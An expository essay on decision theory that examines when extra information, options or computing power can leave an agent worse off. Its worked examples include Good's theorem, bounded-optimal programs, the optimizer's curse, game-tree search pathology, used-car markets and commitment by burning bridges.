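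Ahmed and Salow describe a variant in which she can't avoid the loss by noticing which bet attracts her and buying the other. She sees the hand for slightly longer at odd positions, which lets her locate it exactly, but she doesn't notice the extra time. She then always prefers to bet on "odd", so she can't tell from her preference whether the position is odd or even. She wins 40 cents half the time and loses 60 cents half the time, for an average loss of 10 cents.

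A second reply is that a glance would leave her most confident in the true position. That would remove the problem if she gave each neighbouring position a probability of 1/4 or less. But Ahmed and Salow only need flatter probabilities to be possible, because they want to show that Good's theorem isn't a platitude. When the claim is about a particular agent, we can test her probabilities. If her bets on "odd" and "even" lose far more often than her stated confidence implies, her observations are misleading her.

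### Looking that changes the problem

Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives cases in which the decision to look is connected with the payoffs. In one, an agent must choose between a black box and a white box, and may first look out the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor put $1 in the black box if she predicted that the agent would look, and $2 in the white box if she predicted that he wouldn't. The other box is empty. The agent thinks the two predictions are equally likely.

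If he doesn't look, he takes the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If he looks, he becomes confident that the predictor foresaw it and takes the black box, which is worth only $0.50 by his present probabilities. Schwarz assumes causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they cause, so the agent doesn't treat looking as a way to change what is in the boxes. The harm comes from learning that he has looked, not from what he learns about the rain.

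In a second case, a psychologist put $1 in one of two boxes, choosing the one she thinks the agent would take without further evidence. A friend offers the agent a note saying which box holds the dollar, and he thinks the note has a 90% chance of being correct. If he ignores it, he can expect $1, because the psychologist knows his dispositions. If he reads it, he will follow it and expect $0.90. In Good's proof, the value of an uninformed choice is the expected utility of the best single act. That figure is $0.50 here, because each box seems to have only an even chance of containing the dollar, but choosing without the note is worth $1.

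Other parts of the proof fail in two further cases. In the first, someone who learns the villain's identity before reading a crime novel no longer enjoys it, so the information changes the utility of an outcome. The second is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can look into the closed box, which a predictor has filled according to what she expects the agent to choose.

Schwarz shows that a repaired proof needs two conditions. First, the probability of each possible observation must not depend on whether the agent looks or on which act he takes. Second, when a given fact holds, each act must be as likely to produce a given utility whether or not the agent has observed that fact. The repaired proof still assumes that an uninformed choice is worth as much as its best single act, so it doesn't cover the case of the psychologist's boxes.

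A farmer who listens to the radio meets these conditions because the weather doesn't depend on whether she listens. For other agents, we can compare how often each state occurs when they look and when they don't. If the frequencies differ, we can randomly assign which agents look to test whether looking causes the difference.

### Act on the answer without learning it

Ahmed and Salow replace "look before you leap" with a weaker principle, which they call Conditionality. Under this principle, a rational agent makes her act depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can do so freely, whether or not she learns the answer. For example, a farmer could connect a planting machine to a weather gauge that she never reads, and choose in advance which crop it plants for each possible reading.

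The proof is the same as for nested options, because the policies for the machine include planting the same crop after every reading. The agent only has to be able to rank the policies consistently. She doesn't have to conditionalize or maximize expected utility, so the principle also holds for the risk-avoidant farmer, who would set the machine to plant C every time. In the clock example, a device that sensed the hand's position could place the right bet and win 40 cents each time.

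Good's theorem follows from Conditionality if two claims hold. First, looking must give the agent the complete answer to a question she could have stated in advance. Second, choosing after she learns the answer must lead to the same acts as choosing the whole policy beforehand. The first claim fails in the clock case, and the second fails for an agent with Allais's preferences. The second may also fail for Neth's Ann, if she overreacts to the first flip.

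Conditionality still ranks policies by the agent's own beliefs, so it can't protect a farmer who trusts a worthless gauge.

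## Compare agents that differ in computation

A faster computer helps a farmer work out what follows from her beliefs, such as which of her nine planting policies has the highest expected utility, but it gives her no new information about the weather. In our decision model, that help has no value. The laws of probability require an agent to give probability 1 to every logical truth, so an ideal Bayesian, meaning an agent who obeys those laws and conditionalizes, already knows every consequence of her beliefs. She is certain to observe the same result of a calculation whatever the season, and by Good's theorem such an observation has zero value.

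Skyrms's version of the theorem covers an agent whose probabilities change only because it thinks. But the agent must start out uncertain about something it could have calculated, which an ideal Bayesian never is. To model computation, we therefore have to drop the assumption of unlimited reasoning. We can restrict the programs an agent can run, let it choose imperfectly, or let it misjudge the value of its options. Whether more computation helps depends on which of these limits the agent has.

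### The best program for a machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian model a limited agent as a program running on a machine. At each time step, the program receives an observation and the machine runs it a little further, so it may produce an act or still be calculating. The value $V(l,M)$ of program $l$ on machine $M$ is the expected utility of what the agent ends up doing, including any harm from acting late. If $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs the machine can run, the bounded-optimal program is

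$$l_M=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M).$$

A perfectly rational agent would follow the best possible rule for turning observations into acts, even if no machine could carry it out in time. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game would find the right move, but might take $10^{50}$ times too long and lose on the clock. A bounded-optimal program scores the most points possible within the time limit. Such a program always exists because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs.

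We can now compare machines with the theorem for nested options. Suppose a second machine $M'$ can run every program of $M$ so that it produces the same acts at the same moments. It can then imitate the first machine's best program, so

$$V(l_{M'},M')\ \ge\ V(l_M,M).$$

Speed alone doesn't guarantee higher expected utility. A program that acts as soon as it finishes calculating will act earlier on a faster machine, which does harm if acting early is a mistake. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a starter's pistol, the opposite of a deadline. The faster machine must be able to wait. Other players also must not react to its extra power, since in some repeated games players with limited memory can cooperate where unlimited ones would not.

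In an example with Russell and Subramanian's numbers, a faster machine gets a strictly higher expected reward only if it can finish a better procedure before the deadline. The machine has three procedures for choosing an act, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline falls after 6 seconds, the best program runs the 5-second procedure and gets 0.5. On a machine twice as fast, the 7-second procedure takes 3.5 seconds, so the best program gets 0.7. A machine that is 10% faster gains nothing, because the longest procedure still takes about 6.4 seconds.

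Extra speed can also make up for a less suitable program. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds, and that the agent then acts on the best procedure it has completed. One optimal program for the original machine runs the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one, for an expected reward of 0.25. A general-purpose program, designed without knowledge of the deadline, runs the 2-second procedure twice and then the 7-second one. On a machine four times as fast, its expected reward is about 0.55. Russell and Subramanian proved that such general-purpose programs exist for a wide class of deadlines and time costs, and that they need a machine faster by only a constant factor.

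All this assumes that someone has found the best program, but an agent that learns its procedures from experience may end up with a worse one. If each learned procedure is at most $\epsilon$ worse than the best one with the same running time, and the agent misjudges the value of each by at most $\epsilon_q$, then the learned program is at most $\epsilon+2\epsilon_q$ worse than the bounded-optimal one. In the example with the 6-second deadline, if both errors are 0.05, the faster machine still achieves at least 0.55, compared with the slower machine's 0.5. If both are 0.1, the guarantee drops to 0.4, and we can no longer say which machine does better.

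### An agent that usually chooses well

A simpler model leaves out programs and describes only how strongly an agent favours better options. Let $p_0(a)$ be the default probability of act $a$, $U(a)$ its expected utility and $\beta$ the agent's selection strength. The agent takes act $a$ with probability

$$p_\beta(a)=\frac{p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b p_0(b)\,e^{\beta U(b)}}.$$

At $\beta=0$ the agent follows its default, and as $\beta$ grows without limit it takes the best act that the default doesn't exclude. Between these extremes, its expected utility $m(\beta)=\sum_a p_\beta(a)U(a)$ never falls, which we can prove in two steps:

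1. Differentiating the formula gives $\dfrac{d p_\beta(a)}{d\beta}=p_\beta(a)\,[U(a)-m(\beta)]$. Acts that are better than the agent's current average become more likely, and worse ones become less likely.
2. Multiplying by $U(a)$ and adding over all acts gives
$$m'(\beta)=\sum_a p_\beta(a)\,U(a)\,[U(a)-m(\beta)]=\sum_a p_\beta(a)\,[U(a)-m(\beta)]^2.$$

The last expression is the variance of $U(a)$ across the acts the agent might take. A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if all those acts are equally good.

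For a farmer without a forecast whose default gives her three crops equal probability, the results are:

| β | Chance of planting C | Expected utility | Variance | Crops examined, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 5.58 | 0.42 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 5.85 | 0.16 | 2.6 |
| No limit | 1 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The last column connects β to computation, using a procedure like the one in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, by Pedro Ortega and colleagues. The farmer draws a crop at random and accepts it with probability $e^{\beta(U(a)-6)}$, where 6 is the highest utility she could get. Otherwise she puts it back and draws again. She ends up choosing each crop with exactly the probability the formula gives. A higher β makes her more likely to reject a crop worth less than 6, so she examines more crops. Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar search through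 a million policies. The number of policies inspected grew roughly in proportion to β, while each further increase in effort added less utility. The total number of policies made no difference as long as the distribution of their utilities stayed the same.

We can also treat β as the result of a trade-off. Bhandari (2026), in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, describes an agent that pays for every departure from its default and maximizes

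$$\sum_a p(a)\,U(a)-\frac1\beta\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}.$$

The second sum measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from the default, in units of information, and the solution is the formula above. The farmer uses 0.38 bits to reach β = 1, which adds 0.58 to her expected utility. Going from β = 2 to certainty takes another 0.64 bits and adds only 0.15. The information used rises with β, since its derivative is β times the variance, although Bhandari mistakenly writes that it falls. Further information adds utility at a rate of 1/β per nat (about 1.44 bits).

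The result is less obvious when an agent makes a series of choices, because a higher β also changes the later choices on which the value of an early act depends. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, shows that expected total reward still never falls in a finite Markov decision process with discounting. His agent maximizes $J+H/\beta$, where $J$ is its expected total reward and $H$ measures how random its choices are over time. Let policy 1 be best for $\beta_1$ and policy 2 for a lower $\beta_2$. Each is at least as good as the other by its own standard:

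$$J_1+\frac{H_1}{\beta_1}\ge J_2+\frac{H_2}{\beta_1},\qquad J_2+\frac{H_2}{\beta_2}\ge J_1+\frac{H_1}{\beta_2}.$$

Adding the two inequalities shows that $H_2\ge H_1$. By the left-hand one, $J_1-J_2\ge(H_2-H_1)/\beta_1\ge0$.

These proofs compare agents with the same options, default and utility scale. The scale matters because multiplying all utilities by 10 and dividing β by 10 leaves every choice probability unchanged, so we can't compare the β of two agents whose utilities have different units. The options matter because an agent with a finite β sometimes chooses bad ones. If the farmer with β = 1 also gets seed for crop D, worth 3, her expected utility falls from 5.58 to 5.49. The theorem for nested options doesn't apply to her, because it assumes that she picks the best option.

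The default can matter more than β. An agent with β = 0 whose habit is to plant C every year gets 6, which beats any farmer who starts from equal probabilities and has a limited β. The default also depends on how we list the options. If we count ten almost identical varieties of B as separate crops and give every crop the same default probability, the farmer with β = 1 expects only 4.87. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The model picks one of the paraphrases 91% of the time. He suggests testing whether the formula fits an agent whose default gives all options equal weight by adding or removing other options and checking whether the odds between two fixed ones stay the same.

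### Errors in the estimates

The formula for β uses the true expected utility of each act. An agent with limited computation usually has to estimate it, and the act with the highest estimate tends to be one the agent has overestimated. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that we should expect the chosen act to be worth less than its estimate, even if no individual estimate is biased.

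Suppose the true values of the options come from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each estimate adds an independent error from the same distribution. An agent that picks the highest estimate gets these averages:

| Options examined | Estimate of the chosen option | Its true value | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
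| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

True values and errors have the same variance, so on average half of a high estimate is error. Searching through more options still raises the average true value of the chosen option, but the agent overestimates that value by more. If the agent pays 2 to choose among ten options because it expects to get 2.18, it gets 1.09 on average and so loses 0.91.

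The disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others. With three options and standard normal errors, it averages 0.85 if all three have the same true value. If their true values are 1 apart, it averages 0.54 and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are 3 apart, it averages 0.07 and the agent picks the best option 98% of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's correction (2007), which replaced numbers that understated the problem, such as 0.22 for true values 1 apart.

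*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias from Jensen's inequality and relates it to overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits noise in its data. Good's theorem follows from the same inequality, which implies that the average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the averages. But Good's agent compares options using probabilities that already allow for errors in the signal, so the gain she expects is unbiased under her own prior. An agent that uses raw estimates without this correction mistakes some of their error for gain.

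Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior. In the example with normal distributions, the agent should halve every estimate, and its estimate for the option it picks will then be right on average. But halving doesn't change the order of the estimates, so the agent picks the same option and gets the same utility. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with choosing treatments after an experiment, makes this distinction between accurate estimates and good choices precise. Regret, the shortfall from the best available treatment, depends only on which treatment the experimenter selects and not on its estimate.

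More search can lower the true value of the option an agent chooses when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose a farmer knows that her usual crop is worth 1. She also tests new crops, which are all worth 0, and her estimates of their value have standard normal errors. If she plants the crop with the highest estimate, she keeps her usual crop only when her estimates for all the new crops are below 1. Her expected utility is 0.84 after testing one new crop, 0.18 after ten and almost 0 after a hundred. She could avoid the loss by shrinking the uncertain estimates towards the average value of new crops, but she would need evidence about that average.

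### Deeper search in games

Game-playing programs look several moves ahead, rate the positions they reach, and assume each player will choose the move rated best for that player. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that looking further ahead makes the choice worse in an infinite class of games. Programmers had long believed that it would always improve the choice.

The effect appears in one of the simplest of these games. Each position is a win for one side if both play perfectly. A player in a winning position has one move that keeps the win and one that gives it away, while a player in a losing position has two moves that both lose. The program rates each position wrongly 10% of the time, and its errors are independent.

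If the program looks one move ahead, it chooses correctly 90% of the time. Suppose it looks two moves ahead. After the good move, both of the opponent's replies leave the program winning, so it rates the good move as a win only if it rates both positions correctly, which has probability $0.9^2=0.81$. After the bad move, one reply leaves it winning and the other leaves it losing. It rates the bad move as a win only if it is right about the winning position and wrong about the losing one, with probability 0.09. It tosses a coin if the two moves get the same rating, so it chooses correctly with probability $\tfrac12(1+0.81-0.09)=0.86$. Repeating this calculation gives:

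| Moves ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the right move | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

As the search gets deeper, both moves become more likely to receive the same rating, so the choice between them becomes closer to random. The only exception is a search that reaches the end of the game, because it no longer needs the ratings.

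Deeper search can hurt even when ratings become more reliable near the end of a game, as they do in real programs. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found this in a game where two players take turns cutting a board of random ones and zeros in half and discarding one half, until the last remaining square decides the winner. Counting the ones is a reasonable way to rate a board, and its accuracy rises dramatically towards the end. Deeper search mostly helped with seven or fewer moves left, but in longer games it increasingly hurt unless it almost reached the end.

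Nau noted that chess and checkers programs seemed to be unaffected, and later work explains much of the difference. In his games, the values of neighbouring positions are largely unrelated, whereas in chess a strong position usually leads to other strong ones. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) found that the harm is greatest when players have many moves, neighbouring positions have unrelated values and the ratings take only a few distinct values, according to the summary in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022). The harm is not widespread in real games, but it occurs in parts of chess and in some variants of the board game kalah.

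The effect of deeper search also depends on how a program represents its errors. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) compares two similar models, one that rates each position as a win or a loss and one that gives it a score with random noise. Deeper search does harm only in the win-or-loss model. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Abramson (2013) removed the harm in an experiment by letting the program recognize wins before the bottom of the tree.

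Nguyen and Ramanujan extended the question to Monte-Carlo tree search, which repeatedly explores promising moves and averages the results. They proved that in games where every wrong move loses, a larger search budget can lead to worse choices even if the program rates every position perfectly, because the averages after a good and a bad first move become too similar to tell apart. But the theorem applies only to programs that explore almost indiscriminately. With a budget of 1,000 positions, the weight on exploration must be at least about 8,500, although a game is worth only 1 or −1. Their experiments, which are better evidence for ordinary settings, suggest that the problem arises in a range of artificial games.

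None of this contradicts the result about machines. A machine that can look ten moves ahead can also look one move ahead, so its best program does at least as well as a slower machine's best program. But a fixed program that uses all the computation it has can do worse when given more. An agent with no opponent can have the same problem, and *Lookahead Pathology in Real-Time Path-Finding* (2006) proposes choosing the search depth separately for each situation.

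### Long plans and inaccurate models

Looking further ahead also makes an agent rely more on its model of the world. Suppose a farmer can plant crop C, which yields 6 a year, or an orchard, which yields nothing for two years and then, according to her model, 10 a year. She chooses crop C if she plans two years ahead, but she plants the orchard if she plans ten years ahead, because she then expects 80 from the orchard and 60 from crop C. If the model is right, she ends up with 20 more than crop C would have yielded, but if the orchard yields only 5 a year after the first two years, she gets 40, which is 20 less.

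*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang et al., 2015) showed that an agent which estimates its model from limited data can get a better policy by planning over a shorter horizon than the one used to evaluate its results. The reason is close to the optimizer's curse. With a longer planning horizon, more policies could come out best, and some of them look good only because of errors in the model. With more data, the agent can plan further ahead before these errors outweigh the benefit.

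*Teamwork under extreme uncertainty* (2022) describes a similar difficulty in a program that plays Pokémon battles. For each extra turn it looks ahead, the program has to guess the opponent's decision, the hidden properties of the opponent's team and the outcome of random events. Its developers concluded that looking too far ahead made its decisions worse, although it did need to look ahead somewhat. This is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison because it rests on the developers' own analysis of games and the program also faced an opponent.

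### The cost of time spent thinking

Even accurate reasoning can lower an agent's utility by more than it adds. Suppose examining each crop in the random search reduces the farmer's utility by 0.5. At β = 0 she examines one crop, and her expected utility is 4.5. At β = 1 she examines two on average and expects about 4.58, which is roughly the most she can achieve with this procedure. If she insists on the best crop, she examines three on average and expects 4.5 again, so she does no better than if she picked a crop at random.

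I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should maximize expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". But working out how long to think also takes time, which the agent would have to take into account too. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* points out that finding the best sequence of calculations for one decision may be harder than making the decision itself. A bounded-optimal program avoids this regress because its score includes all the time it uses, including the time it spends deciding what to calculate. The designer still has to find that program, and the score doesn't include the work of finding it.

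If each second of running time reduces utility by the same amount $c$, the best program runs the single procedure with the highest expected reward minus $c$ times its running time. With the three procedures from before and $c$ = 0.05, this is the 7-second procedure, worth 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35. On a machine twice as fast, it is worth 0.525. The faster machine is therefore worth buying only if its extra cost per decision is less than 0.175. If $c$ is only 0.01, that limit falls to 0.035.

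## Check whether others respond to the agent's abilities

The proofs so far assume that the agent's environment stays fixed while her abilities grow. That is true of the weather, which doesn't depend on a farmer's seed or forecasts, but not of her landlord, who may raise the rent when he learns that she can grow a better crop. If other people respond to what an agent can do, knows or would do, a more capable agent faces a different environment from a less capable one and may end up worse off.

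We can separate the effect of the ability from the effect of the response. Let $r(\Pi)$ be how others behave when they believe the agent has policy set $\Pi$, and let $V(\Pi,r)$ be the expected utility of her best policy in $\Pi$ when others behave as $r$. If her policy set grows from $\Pi_1$ to $\Pi_2$, and others know it, her value changes by

$$\big[V(\Pi_2,r(\Pi_1))-V(\Pi_1,r(\Pi_1))\big]+\big[V(\Pi_2,r(\Pi_2))-V(\Pi_2,r(\Pi_1))\big].$$

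The first bracket is her gain if others behave as before, which can't be negative by the theorem for nested options. The second bracket is the effect of their response, which can be positive or negative. When the farmer with crops A and B acquired crop C and her landlord raised the rent by 2, the first bracket was 1 and the second was −2.

### Information in a sale

A car is equally likely to be good or bad. It is worth 20 more to the buyer than to the seller in either case:

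| | Worth to the seller | Worth to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Good car | 80 | 100 |
| Bad car | 0 | 20 |

Suppose the seller and the buyer measure utility in money and always split the expected surplus from a sale equally. If neither knows the car's condition, it is worth 40 on average to the seller and 60 to the buyer, so they agree on a price of 50.

Now suppose the seller inspects the car and the buyer knows it. If the car is good, he won't accept less than 80. She would pay at most 60 even if he were willing to sell the car whether it was good or bad, so she concludes that he will sell only if it is bad. He sells a bad car for 10 and keeps a good one. Before the inspection, he therefore expects $\tfrac12(10)+\tfrac12(80)=45$, less than he would get without inspecting.

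If he inspects the car secretly, the buyer still offers 50. He sells a bad car at that price and keeps a good one, so he expects 65. If he hasn't inspected the car but the buyer wrongly thinks he has, she offers 10, and he keeps a car worth 40 to him on average.

| | Buyer thinks he hasn't inspected | Buyer thinks he has inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Seller hasn't inspected | 50 | 40 |
| Seller has inspected | 65 | 45 |

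Inspecting the car raises the seller's expected utility whatever the buyer thinks, by 15 in one column and 5 in the other. But he does worse if the buyer thinks he is informed, whether or not he is. A public inspection changes both what he knows and what the buyer thinks, and it lowers his expected utility from 50 to 45. The buyer's expected gain also falls, from 10 to 5, because good cars stay with a seller who values them less than she does.

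The buyer doesn't have to be certain. Suppose she thinks the seller has inspected the car with probability $q$. At any price between 40 and 80, an uninformed seller will sell her any car, while an informed one will sell her only a bad car. The average car she gets is then worth

$$\frac{60-50q}{1-q/2}.$$

This is about 47 if $q$ is 1/2, and it drops below 40 if $q$ is above 2/3. An uninformed seller won't accept less than 40, so her suspicion then prevents even him from selling. If inspections are free and invisible, she has good reason to be suspicious, because the table shows that every seller gains by inspecting, whatever she thinks. A seller would then do better if he could prove that he hadn't inspected.

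The economist George Akerlof described this problem in the market for used cars in 1970. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* discusses two remedies. One is for dealers to certify a car's quality and back the claim with a warranty, which gives buyers the same information as dealers. In the example, good cars would then sell for 90 and bad ones for 10, so the seller would again expect 50. The other is to make dealers as ignorant as their customers.

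### When extra information can't hurt

In *The Positive Value of Information*, Neyman (1991) objects to comparing 50 with 45 because the numbers come from different games. In one, everyone knows that the seller is uninformed, and in the other, everyone knows that he is informed. Neyman argues that we should compare the two situations within one larger game. He proves that, in such a game, a player whose information improves while everyone else's stays the same can't be worse off in equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that nobody can gain by changing only their own.

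In the car sale, the larger game could begin with a coin toss that decides whether the seller inspects the car. If the buyer doesn't see the result, her offer can't depend on it. An informed seller can then accept or refuse exactly as an uninformed one would, so he does at least as well. The comparison is between two numbers in the same column of the table, where information always helps.

Neyman's theorem explains where the harm comes from, but it doesn't help a seller decide whether to inspect the car while the buyer watches. Inspecting it changes her information as well as his, so he needs to compare 50 with 45.

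Another difficulty is that many games have several equilibria. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) points out that adding noise to a player's information changes all of them and may change how many there are, so the choice of which ones to compare is arbitrary. The car sale avoids this only because we assumed an equal split. Without that assumption, an uninformed seller might get any price from 40 to 60. A seller whom the buyer knows to be informed might get anything from 0 to 20 for a bad car, so his expected utility would be between 40 and 50. If he bargained badly when uninformed and got 42, but bargained well when informed and got 18 for a bad car, his expected utility would rise to 49. The inspection lowers his expected utility unless his share of the surplus at least doubles.

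The harm doesn't depend on this choice, however. Wheeler describes a game by the economist Martin Osborne that has only one equilibrium both before and after a player becomes informed. The second player can play safe or guess which of two equally likely states is the true one. The first player can trust her or protect himself. With one choice of Osborne's payoffs, the results are as follows, with the first player's utility given first:

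| | She plays safe | She guesses right | She guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| He trusts her | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| He protects himself | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |

If she doesn't know the state, a guess is worth 1.5 to her when he trusts her and 0.15 when he doesn't, so she plays safe either way. He therefore trusts her, and both get 2. If she knows the state, a correct guess is always her best choice. He foresees this and protects himself, which leaves her with 0.3 and him with 1. If she learned the state secretly, he would still trust her, and she would get 3.

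She can't solve the problem by promising to play safe, because he knows that once he trusts her, she gains 1 by breaking the promise. In a decision against nature, an agent can usually ignore information she doesn't want to use, but here she would also have to convince someone else that she will ignore it.

### Public news and insurance

Informing both sides restores the market for cars, but the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that it can destroy a market for insurance. Suppose hail will destroy the crop in one of two orchards, each equally likely to be hit, and the owner of the other orchard will earn 100. Both owners dislike risk, and their utility is the square root of what they earn. If they agree in advance to share the earnings equally, each is certain to get 50, which has utility 7.07.

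If a reliable forecast shows where the hail will fall before the owners sign the agreement, the one whose orchard is safe has no reason to sign. Before the forecast, each owner therefore has an even chance of utility 10 or 0, which gives an expected utility of 5. The forecast makes both worse off, although they have the same information and neither tries to deceive the other.

Information that people can act on may be worth more than the insurance it destroys. Suppose an owner who knows that hail is coming can save half the crop, worth 50, by picking early. With the forecast and no sharing agreement, each owner has an expected utility of 8.54, compared with 7.07 from sharing without the forecast. The owners would do best to sign the agreement before hearing the forecast, since they would then share 150 and each get 75, with a utility of 8.66.

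The value of public information depends on the market. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2003) identify classes of industries in which public information has positive value and others in which it has negative value.

### Giving up options

Extra options can do harm in the same way as extra information. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can strengthen their position by giving up some of their own options, as an army does when it burns the bridges behind it. Suppose an army defends a town and an attacker must decide whether to advance:

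| | Defender's utility | Attacker's utility |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10 | 0 |
| Attack, and the defender retreats | 4 | 6 |
| Attack, and the defender fights | 1 | −5 |

If there is a bridge, the defender will retreat when attacked, because he gets 4 by retreating and 1 by fighting. The attacker knows this and advances. If the defender burns the bridge, he will have to fight, so the attacker stays away and the defender gets 10.

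Burning the bridge helps only because the attacker responds. If he doesn't notice the bridge is gone, he attacks, and the defender gets 1 instead of 4. Burning it therefore makes sense only if the defender thinks the chance of the attacker noticing is more than 1/3. The plan also fails if the attacker has already made his own retreat impossible, since he will then attack whether or not the bridge is standing.

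The defender could get 10 without burning anything if the attacker expected him to fight. A threat alone may not convince the attacker, because the defender would prefer to retreat if the attack came. Schelling's solution was to remove the option to retreat.

### Games with opposed interests

These reversals can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where whatever one player gains, the other loses. If $\Pi$ is a player's policy set and $\Sigma$ is the opponent's, the utility she can guarantee is

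$$G(\Pi)=\max_{x\in\Delta(\Pi)}\ \min_{y\in\Sigma}\ U(x,y),$$

where $\Delta(\Pi)$ contains every lottery over her policies. Let $x^*$ be the lottery that guarantees the most. If she gets more options, she can still choose $x^*$, and its expected utility against each policy of the opponent is the same as before. Her guaranteed utility therefore can't fall. It makes no difference if the opponent knows about her new options, because the minimum already allows for his best reply.

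This much is true in any game if the opponent's options and the utilities stay the same. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, implies that in a finite zero-sum game, each player's expected utility in equilibrium is exactly what that player can guarantee. In other games, players usually expect more than their guarantee, and they can lose the excess when others respond. The car seller can guarantee 40 by keeping the car, whether or not he has inspected it, but he expects 50 if he hasn't inspected it and 45 if the buyer knows he has. The defender lowers his guarantee from 4 to 1 by burning the bridge, but he ends up with 10.

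The same proof covers information, because an informed player can still use any policy that ignores the information. Suppose a poacher chooses one of two pools to fish in, and only one contains fish. A warden, who doesn't know which, guards one of them. If the poacher fishes in the right pool while the warden guards the other, the poacher gains 1 and the warden loses 1. The poacher's expected payoff is 1/4 if he doesn't know which pool has fish and 1/2 if he does. Even if the warden knows that the poacher is informed, he can't reduce the poacher's expected payoff below 1/2.

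Extra information can lose its value if using it reveals it. Suppose the poacher returns every night, the fish stay in the same pool, and the warden sees where he goes but not what he catches. If the poacher always goes to the right pool, the warden will soon guard it every night. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who developed the theory of such repeated games in the 1960s, showed how much an informed player can gain in the long run. Here the poacher can average no more than about 1/4 a night, which he could also get by choosing pools at random. Over many nights, his knowledge adds almost nothing to his average, but it never leaves him worse off. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, work out when one kind of signal is better than another for a player in such games.

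Few real conflicts meet the condition exactly. Two chess players who care only about winning come close. But buyers and sellers both gain from a sale even when they disagree about the price, and most enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that would ruin them both.

The result also doesn't extend to three players. In a classic puzzle, three people fight a duel until only one is alive. One always hits his target, another hits 80% of the time and the last hits 50%. They draw lots for the firing order and then take turns. The two better shots aim at each other, while the worst shot fires into the air until one of the other two is dead. The perfect shot survives 30% of the time and the worst shot 52%.

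### Players of unequal computing power

The guarantee in a zero-sum game shows that extra computing power can't hurt, but not how much it helps. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied how much it helps players who act through simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. A machine's current state determines its act and, together with the opponent's act, its next state. For example, a machine with two states can cooperate until its opponent defects and then defect forever. Players can choose any machine up to a certain size, including at random.

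In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If both choose at random, each has an expected payoff of 0. A player with a larger machine can expect more than 0 only if it can predict the choices of the player with the smaller machine.

The owner of a machine with $n$ states can defend herself by tossing a coin $n$ times before the game and building a machine that repeats the resulting sequence forever. There are $2^n$ possible sequences, so an opponent needs an enormous machine to be ready for most of them. Ben-Porath proved that if the larger machine's size is any polynomial in $n$, such as $n^{10}$, its long-run advantage disappears as $n$ grows. He also proved that a large enough machine can identify its opponent's machine and then play the best reply forever, but the size this requires grows exponentially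 with $n$.

Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found that in matching pennies, a machine with about $2^n$ states can predict almost every move of a machine with $n$ states. If the larger machine's size grows at a clearly slower exponential rate, its success stays below that level by a definite margin. When the smaller machine has 100 states, $2^{100}$ is about $10^{30}$, but this number is only a guide because the theorem is about the limit for very large machines. Both papers also average the payoffs over infinitely many rounds, and Neyman and Spencer note that they didn't work out how long the stronger player takes to outguess the weaker one.

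A player's extra computing power can backfire when the game isn't zero-sum. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate or defect. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, use these utilities, with the stronger player's first:

| | Weaker player cooperates | Weaker player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
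| Stronger player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If two players with unlimited reasoning know which round will be the last, they will both defect in it. Nothing they do in the round before can change this, so they will defect then too, and so on back to the first round, and each gets 1 per round. Ben-Porath reports an earlier result that even very generous limits on the players' machines can make cooperation possible in this game. Two players who can't keep count of the rounds can't plan to defect in the last one, so they may get close to 3 per round.

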